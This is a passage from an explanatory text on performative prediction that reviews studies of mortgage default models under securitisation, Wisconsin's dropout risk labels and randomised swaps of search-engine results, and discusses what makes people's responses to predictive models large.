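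The comparison between low-documentation and fully documented loans is more convincing. Soft information should matter less when borrowers have fully documented their income and assets. The refitted models did about equally well on both types for loans from 2001 and 2002, but by 2006 the shortfall was 20.1 points for low-documentation loans and 9.8 for fully documented ones. Both types were common in much the same neighbourhoods, so local house prices and unemployment should have affected them similarly. But people who can't document their income may also cope less well with a downturn, which would produce the same pattern.

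*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the journal version of the study, again found that a model from the period of low securitisation underpredicted defaults, especially where soft information was valuable. It made a stronger claim about interest rates than the 2009 version, concluding that lenders came to set them only on the basis of what they reported to investors. The 2009 figures alone would not justify "only", because hard information explained about 57% of the variation in interest rates in 2006, even with the type of loan and the level of documentation included.

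### Models also failed without private securitisation

In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a working paper from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) offer another explanation. They used a database that covers a large part of the US mortgage market and includes loans that lenders kept rather than sold. They fitted separate models to the loans from each year between 2004 and 2016, then used each model to predict defaults in each of the other years. Some models were logistic regressions, and others were random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision rules.

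Both kinds of model quickly became inaccurate outside the year they were fitted to, even after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. The default rate was about 12% for loans from 2007 and 1.4% for home-purchase loans from 2015, although average loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios had stayed fairly stable. The random forests did poorly even though Kiefer and Mayock gave them the actual later changes in unemployment, mortgage rates and house prices.

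In their account, the models fail because the link between a borrower's characteristics and later events keeps changing. Suppose someone buys a home with a 5% down payment and then loses their job. If prices have risen by 10%, they can sell the home and repay the loan. If prices have fallen by 10%, the home is worth less than they owe, so they may default. A model fitted when prices were rising will treat small down payments as fairly safe. It can then fail when prices fall, even if nobody responds to the model or to securitisation.

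The two accounts lead to different advice about old data. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history can make predictions worse because it mixes loans that lenders made under different incentives. Kiefer and Mayock found that fitting to a mix of good and bad years generally made the logistic regressions more stable, though it did little for the random forests. That fits their explanation, since a wider range of economic conditions gives the model more relevant data.

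Their results show that a default model's failure is not enough evidence that lenders changed their behaviour. But they don't show that securitisation had no effect between 2001 and 2006, since both causes could have operated. Lenders also continued to sell loans to government-backed buyers such as Fannie Mae after 2008, so the later market doesn't clearly show how lenders behave when they bear their own risks. The best evidence for the lenders' response comes from findings that a changing economy doesn't easily explain, especially the convergence of interest rates among borrowers with the same score.

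Even if lenders did respond, it is unclear how much they were responding to the models. The models mattered because rating agencies used them to judge loans on hard information alone. But securitisation also grew because investors wanted the loans and because selling them freed capital for new lending. Neither study compares lenders who faced different models at the same time. The mortgage case is therefore fairly good evidence for the Lucas critique, since new incentives seem to have changed the relation the model described. It is weaker evidence for performative prediction, which requires that using the model caused the change.

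### Did dropout warnings change who graduated?

In 2012, Wisconsin introduced a system that predicted each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled them low, moderate or high risk. It recommended that schools look first at the high-risk group, about 11% of pupils. Researchers could compare similar pupils who received different predictions at the same time.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils. The risk labels separated pupils well by whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils did, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. As with the hospital models, this accuracy doesn't show whether the warnings helped.

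Perdomo and colleagues estimated the label's effect with a *regression discontinuity design*, comparing pupils just either side of the fixed cut-off where the label changed. For most pupils, a predicted chance of 75.4% led to a high-risk label and one of 75.6% to a moderate-risk label. Pupils with such similar predictions should be nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off can be attributed to the label.

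Among 1,888 pupils near the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have had no effect or done slight harm. Moving from low to moderate risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, and about 7,000 of them receive the high-risk label. If the effect were 4.8 points for all of them, about 340 more would graduate each year. But this estimate extrapolates from pupils near the cut-off to those with much lower scores, who may respond differently.

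The same effect would do little harm to the model. The state refitted it every year on the latest five groups of pupils whose results were known, and these eventually included pupils who had received warnings. If a group has a 70% chance of graduating without the high-risk label and 74.8% with it, a refitted model that correctly predicts 74.8% still puts the group below the cut-off, so the group keeps its label. Only groups within about five points of the cut-off could lose the label. In the invented school in the third view, help raised graduation by 20 points, enough to move the whole group past the cut-off. The Wisconsin estimates make an effect that large very unlikely, at least near the cut-off.

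The state's predictions were too low. Among pupils with an 80% graduation rate, the predicted chance was about 35% for White pupils and 60% for the others. Most of this error probably has a cause other than the effect of warnings seen in the sepsis example, because gaps of 20 to 45 points are far larger than the estimated effect of the label. Because of the error, a school that helped the pupils with the lowest predicted chances first would also favour White pupils over others at equal risk.

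The effect may have been small because schools lacked the staff or money to act on the warnings. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the system ran until 2023 without prescriptive guidelines on how schools should act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. Perdomo and colleagues left out districts that never logged in to see the scores, so those districts do not explain the result. The comparison may also miss part of the system's effect, because schools could have helped pupils on both sides of the cut-off.

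Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere also showed little effect. In one, with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, slightly fewer pupils were chronically absent after a year, but the other outcomes measured did not improve. Another trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

Deciding where to direct help may not have required individual predictions. Perdomo and colleagues fitted a second model that used only facts about schools and districts. Among the 11% of pupils it ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated, compared with 61% for a model that also used individual records. Both groups had plenty of room for improvement, so the researchers argue that helping either would raise the state's graduation rate by about the same amount. But the simpler model overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools.

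### Swapping two search results

A search engine's ranking affects people much more directly. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this with a browser extension that 85 volunteers used for up to five months. Each time a volunteer searched on Google or Bing, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped some of the results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. It made these changes before the page appeared, and early feedback gave no sign that users noticed. Because the extension chose at random, differences in clicks between the versions can be attributed to the arrangement of the page.

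The researchers analysed about 45,600 clicks, nearly all on Google. When Google's first result stayed in place, it got 43% of clicks. When it swapped places with the second result, its share fell to 24%. Moving it to third place reduced its share by 27 points, more than half. The effect seemed even larger on Bing, but only about 1% of the clicks came from there.

A search engine that treated clicks as a direct measure of quality would rate the same page about 1.8 times as good in first place as in second. In every order the researchers tested, the top result received the most clicks. They note that all these rankings are therefore close to stable, so an engine that ranked pages by their latest clicks might keep whichever order it started with. Quality still affected clicks, since Google's usual first result got more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when the extension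 moved it there.

Advertisements and shopping boxes added to the effect. On pages that normally had a shopping box, the first result got 66% fewer clicks when it was moved to second place with the box and any advertisements showing than when it stayed first without them. In a 2017 competition case, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for similar conduct, moving rival shopping-comparison services down the results while displaying its own prominently. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

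Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a rival site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while it is among the top two results. If a change in how the results are arranged takes away about 53% of those clicks, the site could lose 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of its visitors.

The volunteers were people the researchers had contacted themselves, so they may not be typical users. But the Commission's decision reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom for a move of two places. It is less clear whether the effect would last. If Google permanently put worse results first, people might learn to scroll down or use another search engine, just as the bakery's customers responded differently to brief and lasting price changes.

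The researchers tested only mild changes, though, and a platform could make larger ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the measured effect is therefore a lower bound on the platform's power to steer its users, as long as treating one user doesn't affect the others.

### What makes a response large

The three cases differ in many ways, and none of the studies varied one condition while holding the others fixed, so the following explanations are inferences from a few examples.

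A search engine controls what people see, so it changes their behaviour by reordering a page. A dropout warning works only if a counsellor reads it, the school offers help and the pupil benefits. If a third of newly labelled pupils get extra help and it raises their chance of graduating by 15 percentage points, the average effect of the label is 5 percentage points. A much larger effect would require better help or help for many more pupils.

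A model is harder to avoid when it, or others like it, is widely used. A lender that disliked how one investor valued loans could look for another buyer, but the major rating agencies all relied on hard information, so interviewing borrowers carefully was unlikely to earn a better price anywhere. Rajan and colleagues warn that relying on a few agencies amplifies any error in their models. Similarly, shopping-comparison sites in Europe got up to 82% of their visitors from Google in 2022, and a site that drops in Google's ranking can't easily replace those visitors.

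**Inputs that people can see and influence.** Lenders knew which facts they reported to investors, so they could make loans that looked good on those facts and ignore the rest. Borrowers might also have inflated their credit scores, but Rajan and colleagues found little sign of it. An inflated score should drop soon after the loan, but such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, while the default model did worst for those with low scores. The Wisconsin model used more than 40 inputs, including some that pupils could hardly change, such as family income and school size.

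Behaviour seems more likely to shift when the people who can respond have a lot at stake. Lenders could make money by selling more loans, which gave them a strong reason to change how they worked. But high stakes are not enough, because graduating matters a great deal to pupils, yet the warnings depended on schools with limited resources to help them. High stakes are not always necessary either, since people often click the first search result when little depends on the choice. In the search experiment, the ranking had more influence when there were more candidate pages, perhaps because the top results were then closer in quality and users lost less by choosing the first one.
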